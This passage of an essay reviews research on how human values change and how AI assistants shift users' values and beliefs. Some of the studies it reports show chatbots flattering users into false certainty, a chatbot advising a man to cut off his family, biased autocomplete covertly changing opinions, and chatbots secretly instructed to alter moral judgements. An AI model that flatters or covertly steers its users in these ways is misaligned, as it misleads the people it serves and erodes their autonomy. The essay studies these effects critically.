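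An example based on the cooking game Overcooked has this feature. A player and a robot make soup together. At first she enjoys only delivering the finished dishes, but each onion she puts in a pot makes her like that job more. After one onion she would like both jobs equally, and might want to work in a different part of the kitchen. A robot that maximises her initial reward will stop her from using the onion, even when using it would help them both. The usual argument for goal preservation applies again because her values guide her later moves, but here the robot preserves her initial values by restricting what she can do.

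### Assistants that hold people back

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study lock-in in a population whose circumstances keep changing. A person's values are a list of numbers, $V$. Her assistant has a picture of those values, $M$, which it learned from her past. $E$ stands for the values that would serve her best in present social conditions. Leaving out the influence of other people, her values and the assistant's picture change at these rates:

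$$\dot V = \alpha\,(M - V) + w\,(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda\,(V - M)$$

She learns from experience at rate $w$, which moves her towards $E$. The assistant pulls her towards its picture of her with strength $\alpha$ and updates that picture at rate $\lambda$. While she is changing, the picture is always a little out of date, so the assistant pulls her towards how she used to be.

If conditions change at a steady speed, she ends up following them at a fixed distance. Measured in time steps, her delay is

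$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With the paper's default values of $w = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, she is 20 steps behind if the assistant has no pull ($\alpha = 0$), 40 if $\alpha = 0.1$, and 120 if $\alpha = 0.5$. According to Theorem 4.1, raising $\alpha$ always increases the combined error of the person and her assistant, so no fixed strength above zero is best.

She would have trouble noticing this. In this model, her trust depends only on how well the assistant's picture of her matches her, and that picture is ten steps behind her however strongly the assistant pulls. She therefore relies on the assistant as much when she is 120 steps behind the world as when she is 40. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. When they simulated a sudden large change in conditions, people with strongly pulling assistants stayed badly adapted and kept using them.

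Society may also change more slowly. If institutions adjust to what people value as fast as people learn, the formulas imply that conditions change at half the speed outside forces alone would produce, even with no pull from assistants. The fraction falls to a third when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and to a seventh when it is 0.5.

Nobody in this model gains by changing anyone. The assistants only keep acting on an old picture of their users, but they still influence those users by Carroll and colleagues' definition, because the users would have changed more without them. So if people who use assistants turn out to have unusually stable values, we should not count that as evidence that those people guard their goals.

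The theorem is close to an assumption, though, because an assistant in this model can only pull a user towards her past. It can never tell her anything new, so it could not have got the woman interested in hens. The model also treats values as good when they suit prevailing conditions, which would make a dissident merely slow to adapt. Tomašev and colleagues grant that resisting society is sometimes a moral necessity, and they do not present their measure as an ethical standard, but their remedy depends on that measure. They propose that an assistant should weaken its pull and update its picture of the user faster when she falls behind, which requires knowing which values she ought to be moving towards. Somebody would have to choose those values, as with privileged reward.

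### Flattery and false beliefs

An assistant can also change what people believe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who is unsure whether a claim is true, such as the claim that vaccines are safe. She starts out 50 per cent confident in it and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. Each round goes as follows.

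1. She voices an opinion. If she is 70 per cent confident of one side, she voices that side 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, it flatters her by reporting whatever best supports what she has just said, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
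4. She updates her confidence by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot never flatters.

Each report multiplies her odds by 1.5 in favour of one answer or the other. Twelve more reports for the false answer than for the true one are enough to make her 99 per cent sure of the false one. Once she leans one way, she voices that side more often and then hears more in its favour, even though the chatbot isn't trying to convince her of either answer.

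Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of flattery. Users almost never became 99 per cent sure of the falsehood when the chatbot didn't flatter them, but half did when it flattered them constantly. Flattery in a tenth of rounds was enough to make this outcome clearly more common than with no flattery. The paper cites an estimate that leading models in 2025 flattered users 50 to 70 per cent of the time.

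This user calculates ideally but starts from a false belief about the chatbot, so Chandra and colleagues also model an informed user, who knows how the chatbot works and estimates π as she goes. She does much better, although when π is between 0.1 and 0.5 she still ends up sure of the falsehood more often than she would with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, the flattery becomes obvious and she discounts it.

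Probability theory limits how often an informed user can be misled. If she starts out undecided, at 50 per cent, and has an accurate model of her source, she can become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of flattery she thought possible. The effect in the paper's title is therefore small for informed users. Chandra and colleagues answer that small rates still matter, since 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

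Restricting the chatbot to true reports also helps but doesn't solve the problem, because it can still choose which truths to report. An informed user does worse against a truthful but flattering chatbot than against one that invents evidence, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect.

These are changes of belief. If the user found out how the chatbot had chosen its reports, she ought to drop her conclusion, whereas a change of values need not reverse when she learns its cause. The two can look alike to an observer. Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant, Eugene Torres, who came to believe during weeks of chatbot conversations that he was trapped in a false universe, and who cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. His belief alone could explain his behaviour, though an observer might think he had stopped valuing his family.

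The same loop might also shift values, possibly with less to stop it. In the simulations, truthful reports tend to correct the user's beliefs whenever the chatbot is not flattering her. If a question about what to care about has no true answer, no evidence can correct her in this way. The closest case in the model is constant flattery, where the first opinion a user happens to voice determines what she ends up believing. This is only an analogy, because the model contains no values.

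### What the dynamic-reward model assumes

The model of Carroll and colleagues fits someone in the woman's position much better than Theorem 16 does. It does not require her to have one fixed utility function or to foresee how she will change, and it allows someone else to change her. In the model, her values can also affect the world, because the world's next state can depend on her cognitive state. Theorem 16 excludes this by assuming modification-independence.

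The model handles Alice's wishes about her own values less well. Its reward functions score the system's actions and what happens in the world, but they cannot directly score a change from one reward function to another. Alice's objection to seeing burger advertisements can be scored directly, but her objection to becoming someone who wants burgers counts only if the designers build it into her other scores. Carroll and colleagues list this among the model's limitations.

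The fixed utility function now belongs to the AI system. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the designers choose one of the eight objectives, they can restate the problem as an ordinary one with a single unchanging reward function. The argument for goal preservation could then apply to the system, which would do worse by its current objective if somebody replaced that objective, but the argument still would not apply to Bob.

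The model also requires Bob to have an exact reward function at every moment. Carroll and colleagues define it as whatever the best available technique for learning rewards would produce if applied to him now. This definition fits poorly with the experiments on preferences. Slovic and Lichtenstein's gamblers would have two reward functions at once, one from their choices and another from the prices they set. The woman who could not rank a promotion against a job near her sister would get a precise number for each. If an assistant then helped her decide, her reward function could change in the model even though she had not given up any preference. Carroll and colleagues doubt that hunger or a new belief should count as a change of reward, but they also doubt that anyone can fully separate these from preferences.

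These idealisations do little to weaken the paper's negative conclusion. If designers who knew every reward function exactly would still have no good general objective, designers who have to guess are no better off. The idealisations matter more for predictions about real people, because those depend on the reward values, and Carroll and colleagues chose plausible values for Bob without measuring anyone's. If Bob, once he believed in conspiracy theories, scored them at 5 instead of 100, a real-time system would leave him alone however far ahead it planned.

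Bob also cannot close the app, argue back or ask a friend whether he has been acting strangely, unless the designers include such responses in the probabilities that govern how he changes. Those probabilities are inputs to the model, and they can only come from evidence about people.

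## How do people's values change, and do people resist it?

Most evidence about how people's values change comes from researchers who asked the same people the same questions years apart. None of the studies in this section involves AI, so they give a rough idea of how much people would change anyway. We need to know that before we can attribute a change to an AI assistant.

### How stable values are

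Many of these researchers use psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten broad values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and ask people to rate how important each one is to them. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides, and sorted them into four groups. Self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature) is opposite self-enhancement (success and power), and conservation (security, conformity and tradition) is opposite openness to change.

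In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their priorities "highly stable". The one exception was women's conservation values, whose stability peaked at age 50 and then fell.

A longer Dutch study seems less reassuring at first. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, questioned 1,599 people seven times over twelve years. They measured how well a person's position on a value, relative to everyone else, predicted that person's later position. A correlation of 1 would mean that nobody changed places, and 0 would mean that earlier answers did not predict later ones. The average correlation was 0.53 from one round to the next and 0.44 over the full twelve years.

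Most of the difference between neighbouring rounds must have been temporary, such as a careless answer or a bad week. The correlation was 0.53 after about two years. If all of that change had lasted and each round had added fresh change, the correlation after six rounds would have been about 0.02, but it was 0.44. If the temporary variation stayed the same throughout and lasting change built up steadily, the correlations of 0.53 and 0.44 imply a correlation of about 0.8 between people's underlying values in 2008 and in 2020. The youngest generation changed most, with a twelve-year correlation of only 0.34 before correcting for temporary variation.

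A correlation of this kind misses any change that everyone shares, because people's ranks stay the same if they all change equally. We need averages to detect shared change. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two German panels covering 18 and 26 years and found that all four groups of values kept changing up to about age 40. As people aged, they cared more about self-transcendence and conservation and less about self-enhancement.

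Sociologists have disagreed about whether adults' attitudes and values change at all. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), using 428 measures from six long-running panels, reports lasting changes that are small compared with the stable differences between people, along with large fluctuations from year to year. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues examined 609 survey items in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* and found that change was common but generally small. They think the disagreement arose because researchers asked whether people change rather than how much.

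The assumption that an agent starts with fixed goals is a tolerable approximation for most adults over a few years, though a worse one for people under forty. Adults' values may stay the same because nothing has challenged them, so stability doesn't mean that adults resist change. The surveys are also coarse, so they could miss some changes. For example, a woman who begins to care about hens might rate benevolence exactly as she did before.

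### What life events do

Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies that measured values before and after an event, or simply at two different times. Their average effect was 0.33 standard deviations, but the studies disagreed so much that this average means little. These are the effects they found for each group of values, leaving out combinations with too little data or no significant result:

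| Between the two measurements | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Openness to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only time passed | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Education | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Emigration | | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Economic change in the region | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Deliberate intervention | 0.51 | | 0.50 | |
| War or terrorism | | 0.94 | | |

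People's values changed about as much with the passage of time alone as during a course of education, and more than when people emigrated. So without a comparison group, we can't attribute the changes that followed most of these events to the events themselves. War and economic upheaval had larger effects on conservation values, but these figures come from only three samples for war and two for economic upheaval.

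The table is also odd because every number is positive. Opposite groups of values should move in opposite directions, as they did in four longitudinal studies reported in *The structure of intraindividual value change*. Pop and David looked for change without predicting its direction. If some of their figures record only the size of a change, noise alone would push them above zero.

Yunrui Liu, David Richter and Rui Mata dealt with the missing comparison group in *Individual Differences in Risk Preference* (2026), a study of people's willingness to take risks. They used a German sample of 14,558 people and twelve life events, including marriage and becoming self-employed, and matched people who went through an event with similar people who did not. Risk preference helped to predict who would go through various events, but most events had no significant effect on it afterwards. Risk preference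 isn't a value on Schwartz's list, so events might still change values. But someone who compared the self-employed with employees would have seen a difference in risk preference and could easily have attributed it to the job. Comparing heavy users of AI assistants with everyone else could lead to the same mistake.

### Do people expect to change?

The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues foresees how it will change, but in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson argued that people don't foresee how they will. In one study, they asked 2,717 adults to rate how important each of Schwartz's ten values was to them now, and then either how important it had been ten years earlier or how important it would be ten years later. They compared the predictions of people aged 18 with the memories of people aged 28, and so on up the age range. At every age, people expected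 less change than people ten years older remembered. The gap narrowed with age but remained even among those over 50.

In a smaller study, the researchers asked 170 people what they would pay now for a concert ticket. One group priced a concert in ten years' time by their current favourite band. The other group priced a concert next week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago. The first group offered about $129 on average and the second about $80.

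Comparing past and present values depends on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Jarrett (2013) made this objection in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* gives it some support. British participants remembered more change in their values than they expected in the future (1.61 against 1.09), while Chinese participants gave nearly equal figures (1.18 and 1.10). The two groups made almost the same forecast, so the illusion in the British group came from what they remembered.

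Quoidbach and colleagues anticipated the objection but could check it only for personality. They compared their participants with 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where a higher number means less change, the Americans' actual change was 0.52, while the participants' remembered change was 0.51 and their predicted change was 0.65. The participants therefore seemed to remember past change accurately but underestimate future change.

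This check also has a weakness, because it would make even a perfect forecaster seem to have expected too little change. Someone who takes a test twice will answer slightly differently even if her views haven't changed. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of one point, her two ratings will differ by 1.1 points on average. A forecast made in the same sitting as the first rating contains much less of this noise.

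*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students over a year and 203 graduating students over four months. On average, people expected and remembered less change than their ratings showed. This pattern appeared on every measure except a ten-item personality test, which was more consistent on retesting than the study's five-item test (a correlation of 0.92 after two weeks, compared with 0.80). We would expect this if noise in the ratings produced part of the gap between the change they showed and the change people expected or remembered.

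Their participants also predicted more improvement than they went on to experience. This finding is harder to explain by noise, which should raise as many ratings as it lowers. For values, "improvement" meant coming to rate a value as more important, because a separate group had said they would welcome an increase in nine of the ten values. Participants therefore mostly failed to foresee that some values would come to matter less to them. Omohundro's book lover has to guard against this kind of change, but a person who expects only welcome changes has no reason to resist them.

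The argument over the illusion moved on to life satisfaction. This isn't a value, but a long American survey had measured it and asked people to predict it. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, found that people's satisfaction changed more than they had predicted, ignoring whether it rose or fell. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, got a similar average from the same survey, with 0.97 points of actual change against 0.82 predicted. But when they counted individuals, only 36 per cent had expected too little change, while 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent had expected too much. People up to their fifties tended to expect too much improvement. Both sides calculated correctly, but neither method removes the noise.

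People also misjudge how much others change. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various things change between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents ranked personality traits among the least changeable, below self-esteem and life satisfaction. In panel data on 166,971 people, traits had changed about as much as most of the other things, and often more.

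The assumption of foresight is therefore false for most people, though their foresight is probably better than the first study suggested. They seem to be worst at foreseeing what they will stop caring about.

### Mistaking today's tastes for tomorrow's

People make a related mistake over much shorter periods. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Among workers who would get the snack just after lunch, 42 per cent of those who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy one, compared with 26 per cent of those who had recently eaten. Their hunger when choosing shouldn't have mattered, because it would be gone by the time the snack arrived.

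George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin called this *projection bias* in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). In their simplest model, a person predicts how much she will like something later as

$$(1-\alpha)\times(\text{how much she will really like it}) \;+\; \alpha\times(\text{how much she likes it now})$$

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0 she predicts correctly, and at α = 1 she assumes that her tastes will never change.

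This formula has the same form as the one Bernheim and colleagues use for a person who chooses her worldview, with α in place of λ. But λ measures how much she cares about her present values, while α measures how far those values distort her predictions of her future ones. The ambitious woman in the earlier example rates her career at 6. She rates a quiet job at 2 now but would rate it at 10 if she became family-minded. Suppose she cares only about how satisfied she will be, so her λ is 0, but her α is 0.6. She predicts that she would rate the quiet job at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, which is less than 6, so she stays as she is. A woman who predicts perfectly but has a λ of 0.6 also gets 5.2 and stays as she is, but she does so to protect her values and not because she misjudges her future. We could tell the two apart by giving them convincing evidence of how satisfied they would be, since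 only the first would change her mind.

Projection bias can also hide a wish to preserve one's goals. Suppose a woman judges everything by her present values and would refuse a job if she foresaw how much it would change them. If she underestimates how far the job will change her tastes, she will underestimate how differently she'll behave, and she may accept it. She is then close to the ignorant agent. We therefore can't infer a person's attitude to value change from whether she accepts or refuses a change unless we also know what she expected.

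### Would people take the pill?

The closest thing to a test of Gandhi's pill comes from consumer research. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin's *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008) reports four studies that asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to enhance various traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were. According to a Mind Hacks blog post about the research, *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), people rated reflexes and rote memory as the least fundamental traits, and empathy and kindness as the most.

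This is weaker evidence of goal preservation than it seems, because a drug that makes someone kinder is almost the reverse of Gandhi's pill. If she values kindness now, her kinder self should do well by her present standards, so a realistic agent might well take the drug. She could still refuse out of goal preservation in the strict sense, because a kinder self might give other people's needs more weight against her own than she now thinks right. But the concern participants raised most often was authenticity, or whether the resulting person would really be them.

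The wording of the advertisement also mattered. When Riis and colleagues used a slogan that described the drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in enhancing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. An agent that judged a modification by its consequences would ignore the slogan. These people seem to have been protecting an idea of who they were, and the slogan made the drug compatible with that idea.

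Other studies found that many people want to change. When Erica Baranski and colleagues (2021) asked 13,278 students around the world, about 60 per cent said they were currently trying to change their personalities. In *Volitional Personality Trait Change* (2015), Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley tested whether such efforts work by following two groups of students, 135 and 151 people, for 16 weeks each. Students who wanted to become more extraverted or more emotionally stable, for example, tended to move in that direction by their own ratings. Writing specific plans for when and how to act differently helped the second group change. Vaguer goals had not helped the first group. In a 2019 study of 377 students, Hudson and colleagues set weekly tasks, and only students who completed them changed more.

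Self-ratings may partly reflect what the students hoped was happening. Even if we accept them, these results aren't evidence against goal preservation, because the students chose the changes by their present standards. A student can want to be calmer without agreeing to care about something she now regards as worthless. She may want it because panic ruins her exams, which makes calmness a means to an end, or for its own sake, which is a goal about what kind of person to be and so among the exceptions Bostrom allowed.

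Many people want to be more extraverted, yet in the drug studies, social comfort was one of the traits people were reluctant to enhance. Perhaps people resist some ways of changing, such as taking a drug, more than they resist the change itself. Theorem 16 does not allow for that distinction, because its agent cares only about what its changed self will do.

The evidence on whether people judge by their present goals is mixed and rather thin. The drugs were hypothetical and changed a person's traits. Neither group of studies offered people a change in their final goals that they could see would defeat their present ones.

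### Changes that people do not notice

People can defend a preference only if they notice it changing. Just choosing something can change how much a person likes it. Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate objects, choose between two they rated about equally, and rate them again. People usually rate the chosen object higher the second time and the rejected one lower.

M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that people's ratings of an item they chose can rise, and their ratings of one they rejected can fall, even if their preferences don't change. Suppose a woman's real liking for one poster is 6 and for another is 5, but her ratings are slightly noisy and she first gives both 5.5. When she has to choose, she will usually take the first poster, because she likes it more. When she rates them again, she will on average give 6 and 5, so the chosen poster's rating goes up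 and the rejected one's goes down.

Researchers can correct for this illusion with a comparison group that gives both ratings before choosing. The illusion appears in that group too, so any extra change in ratings among people who choose after the first rating and before the second is a real effect of choosing. In *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that used this kind of correction, with 2,191 participants, and still found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

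These experiments bear on the assumption of fixed goals, particularly where a person's preferences have gaps. If she can't rank two options and picks one arbitrarily, she may come to prefer it, so her own choice fills the gap without anyone persuading her. But most of the experiments tested preferences between everyday items such as posters or snacks, and such preferences are very different from values.

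In experiments on *choice blindness*, researchers lie to people about what they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of face photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained a choice they had never made. In a later experiment, people who had missed a swap tended to choose the originally rejected face when they saw the pair again.

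Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg did the same with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They gave 160 people a paper questionnaire with a hidden flap that reversed the meaning of two statements after they had answered. When participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69 per cent missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

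People who are misled about their own political opinions can still hold changed opinions a week later. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered some of the answers that 140 people gave on political issues. Participants corrected only half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their views had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among people who had also given arguments for those answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. People who were better at analytical reasoning corrected more of the alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

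A person can judge by her present goals only if she knows what they are, and Bostrom suggested that people may let their goals drift because they don't know this precisely. The choice blindness studies support that explanation, at least for opinions. They don't establish it for values, since someone can be unsure of her view on a tax but certain that she loves her sister. And people did catch half of the alterations in the political study.

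The experiments also show another weakness in the list of values that the woman with the assistant might write in January. When somebody else had changed their written record, many of Strandberg's participants trusted it over their own memory. The woman's list would protect her only if nobody, including the assistant, could edit or summarise it.

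## What have AI systems been shown to do to people's values?

AI systems can change people's opinions within minutes. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories and that the effect lasted. Newer experiments have measured views on policy, judgements of right and wrong and, in one case, the values on Schwartz's list.

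Papers often use the word "values" for opinions and moral judgements too, but these can change while a person still cares about the same things.

### Opinions

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell University tested whether a writing tool can change its user's views. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total.

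In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. As some of them typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases that they could accept, which always favoured the tests. Afterwards, their attitudes were nearly half a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than those of people who had written alone. People who had only read the same arguments as a list shifted less.

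About 30 per cent of the people with the tool accepted none of its suggestions, but their attitudes shifted too. They selected themselves, so they may have differed from the control group from the start. But those who turned down every argument for testing were probably more sceptical of it than average, which would tend to hide a shift towards it.

The other experiment dealt with this problem by measuring each person's attitude weeks beforehand. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The attitudes of those given a biased tool shifted towards the side it favoured, while the control group's did not change. The researchers warned some people in advance that the tool was biased and told others straight afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift, as Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete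 doesn't just change how you write*. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people with the tool called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

The researchers did not follow up with participants, so nobody knows how long the shift lasted. That may depend on its cause. If the essay only left one side's arguments fresh in people's minds, the effect should fade quickly. If people inferred their opinion from what they had just written, it might last longer, as it did for Strandberg's participants, who still held altered views a week after defending answers they had never given.

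*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested ordinary chatbots, whereas the Cornell researchers had deliberately biased their tool. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models for about ten minutes. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic, such as tax reform or how chatbots should behave, and the rest discussed travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals from earlier *deliberative polls*. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, argues in small groups and questions experts, and the organisers measure their opinions before and after.

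Hewitt and colleagues found that, on average, conversations with chatbots move people in the same direction as this process does. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations, while people who had talked about travel showed no such pattern. The polls on American politics had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the conversations did not narrow it. The researchers suspect that chatbots agree with their users more than political opponents would, though they did not test this.

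Individual opinions moved by 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. These figures ignore direction, so they include the ordinary inconsistency of people answering the same question twice. Only the averages matched the polls. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt point out in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a chatbot could move people toward the poll results with faulty arguments, or by presenting only one side.

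Chatbots can also appeal to values that people already have. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 336 Americans the same facts about defence spending through one of three chatbots, which framed them in favour of cuts, in favour of increases, or neutrally. Views moved in the expected directions on average, but a third of the conservatives given the pro-cuts chatbot became more committed to their original position, as did over half of the liberals given the pro-increases one.

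This looks like resistance, but some people would give a more extreme answer the second time after talking to any chatbot. The researchers also lost 178 of their 514 recruits to connection errors, short conversations and unfinished surveys. If people who disliked their chatbot were more likely to leave, resistance is more common than it appears in the results.

### Being told you are right

Chatbots can also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases.

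The researchers then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a flattering chatbot, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the rest got one that did not flatter. On a seven-point scale, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a separate experiment, 804 people read a single reply about an imaginary quarrel, and the differences were larger, at about 2 points for being in the right and 1.4 points for willingness to repair the relationship. A later version of the research, with 2,405 people, appeared in *Science*. According to The Decoder, telling people that an AI system had written the reply made no difference.

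The researchers compared two chatbots with each other, so we can't tell how much of the gap each caused. The flattering one may have made people more self-satisfied, or the other may have made them more contrite. The researchers also asked only what people intended to do, not whether anyone later apologised.

Flattery could have caused the whole gap without changing anyone's values. A woman who becomes convinced that she treated her friend fairly has less reason to apologise, however much she cares about fairness and her friend. But the flattering chatbot also mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which hints at another effect. People who get used to thinking about quarrels without considering the other person may in time come to care less about that person's side, though no experiment has followed anyone for long enough to find out.

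Other experiments on flattery also measured beliefs and opinions. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to find the rule behind some numbers. Those who used an ordinary version of GPT became more confident over three rounds, much like those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) reported that flattering chatbots make people's attitudes more extreme and more confident. People often prefer such chatbots anyway, according to *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a longer trial.

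### Moral judgements

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made the boldest claim in this literature in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly, and in another, a teacher hits a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to discuss the act and change the participant's rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts again.

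The direction of persuasion depended on the participant's first rating. If it was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness. (At exactly 5 it chose at random.) Only 26 of the 47 had acts of both kinds, and these are their average ratings:

| What the chatbot argued for | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
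| Leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Nothing (unrelated chat) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues say that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the last two columns are not statistically significant.

A more serious problem with the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they tend to drift even without persuasion. Someone who gives an act a 9 may have been in a severe mood, and she will probably give a lower number the second time. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and in this experiment it would look the same as successful persuasion.

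Ratings could have drifted toward the middle even though the bottom row of the table is flat, because that row averages high and low ratings together, and falls in the high ones could cancel rises in the low ones. The paper's overall measure of persuasion also fails to separate this drift from persuasion. Suppose nobody persuades a participant, but one of her ratings falls from 8 to 7 and another rises from 3 to 4. For acts the chatbot discussed, the measure counts both changes as persuasion and gives a score of 0.23. For the other acts, it subtracts the fall from the rise and gives 0.10.

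Teng and colleagues anticipated the objection and split the ratings from unrelated chats into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, while the ratings the chatbot had tried to change did. This is good evidence that the immediate effect is more than drift, but weaker evidence that persuasion caused it. People who have just discussed the act have a reason to reconsider their rating, whereas people who have just talked about cats can repeat the number they gave five minutes earlier. A chatbot that discussed the act without taking sides would have been a better comparison.

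The check gives less support to the claim that the effect lasted. Between the second rating and the follow-up, the high ratings in the unrelated-chat group fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered did not change. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion persisted, but it also means the gap between the groups was narrowing. If the effect lasted, the chatbot group should still have been further from its first rating than the comparison group was after two weeks, and this check compares only the last two ratings. The shift towards strictness is more convincing because it is much larger, about 1.5 points, but it rests on 26 people.

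The change was also in judgements about particular acts. To encourage leniency, the chatbot was instructed to bring up motives, pressure and whether the harm could be undone. A participant who had not thought about the pressure on the manager could revise her rating while caring as much about fairness as before. If she had come to care less about fairness, we might expect her to want less punishment for the manager too, but the chatbot had no clear overall effect on punishment ratings after two weeks. The phrase "human moral values" in the paper's title therefore overstates what the experiment measured.

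### Values themselves

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, did measure values, using Schwartz's questionnaire. Their 200 American participants gave written advice on three real dilemmas and filled in part of the questionnaire after each. Every dilemma set personal interests against other people's. In one, a person had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner liked the city they lived in.

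For the second dilemma only, 150 participants first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to help people think and never to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed text in which an AI system restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

The researchers scored the balance between personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) and social ones (conservation and self-transcendence). On a six-point scale, this balance moved towards the personal side by 0.31 to 0.43 points more among people who had talked to a chatbot than among those who had read the text. That is between a third and a half of a standard deviation, and values shifted in nearly the same direction with all three chatbots. Most of the change came from self-enhancement, with people placing more value on success and power but not reporting that they cared much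 less about others.

The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants answered without a chatbot. The estimates for the three chatbots ranged from −0.06 to +0.08, and none was statistically significant.

Only one of these experiments measured broad values, and the change it found faded within minutes. This resembles the case of the woman who would rank her promotion higher at her desk than at her sister's kitchen table. The conversation seems to have made some of people's values more prominent without replacing any. A temporary shift can still have permanent results if, for example, the woman accepts the promotion before the shift fades.

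The cause of the shift is not entirely clear. People who had a chatbot spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma, and the extra thinking time could have caused some of it. How much they liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict how far they shifted.

### A year of conversations

None of these experiments comes close to the woman's year with her assistant.

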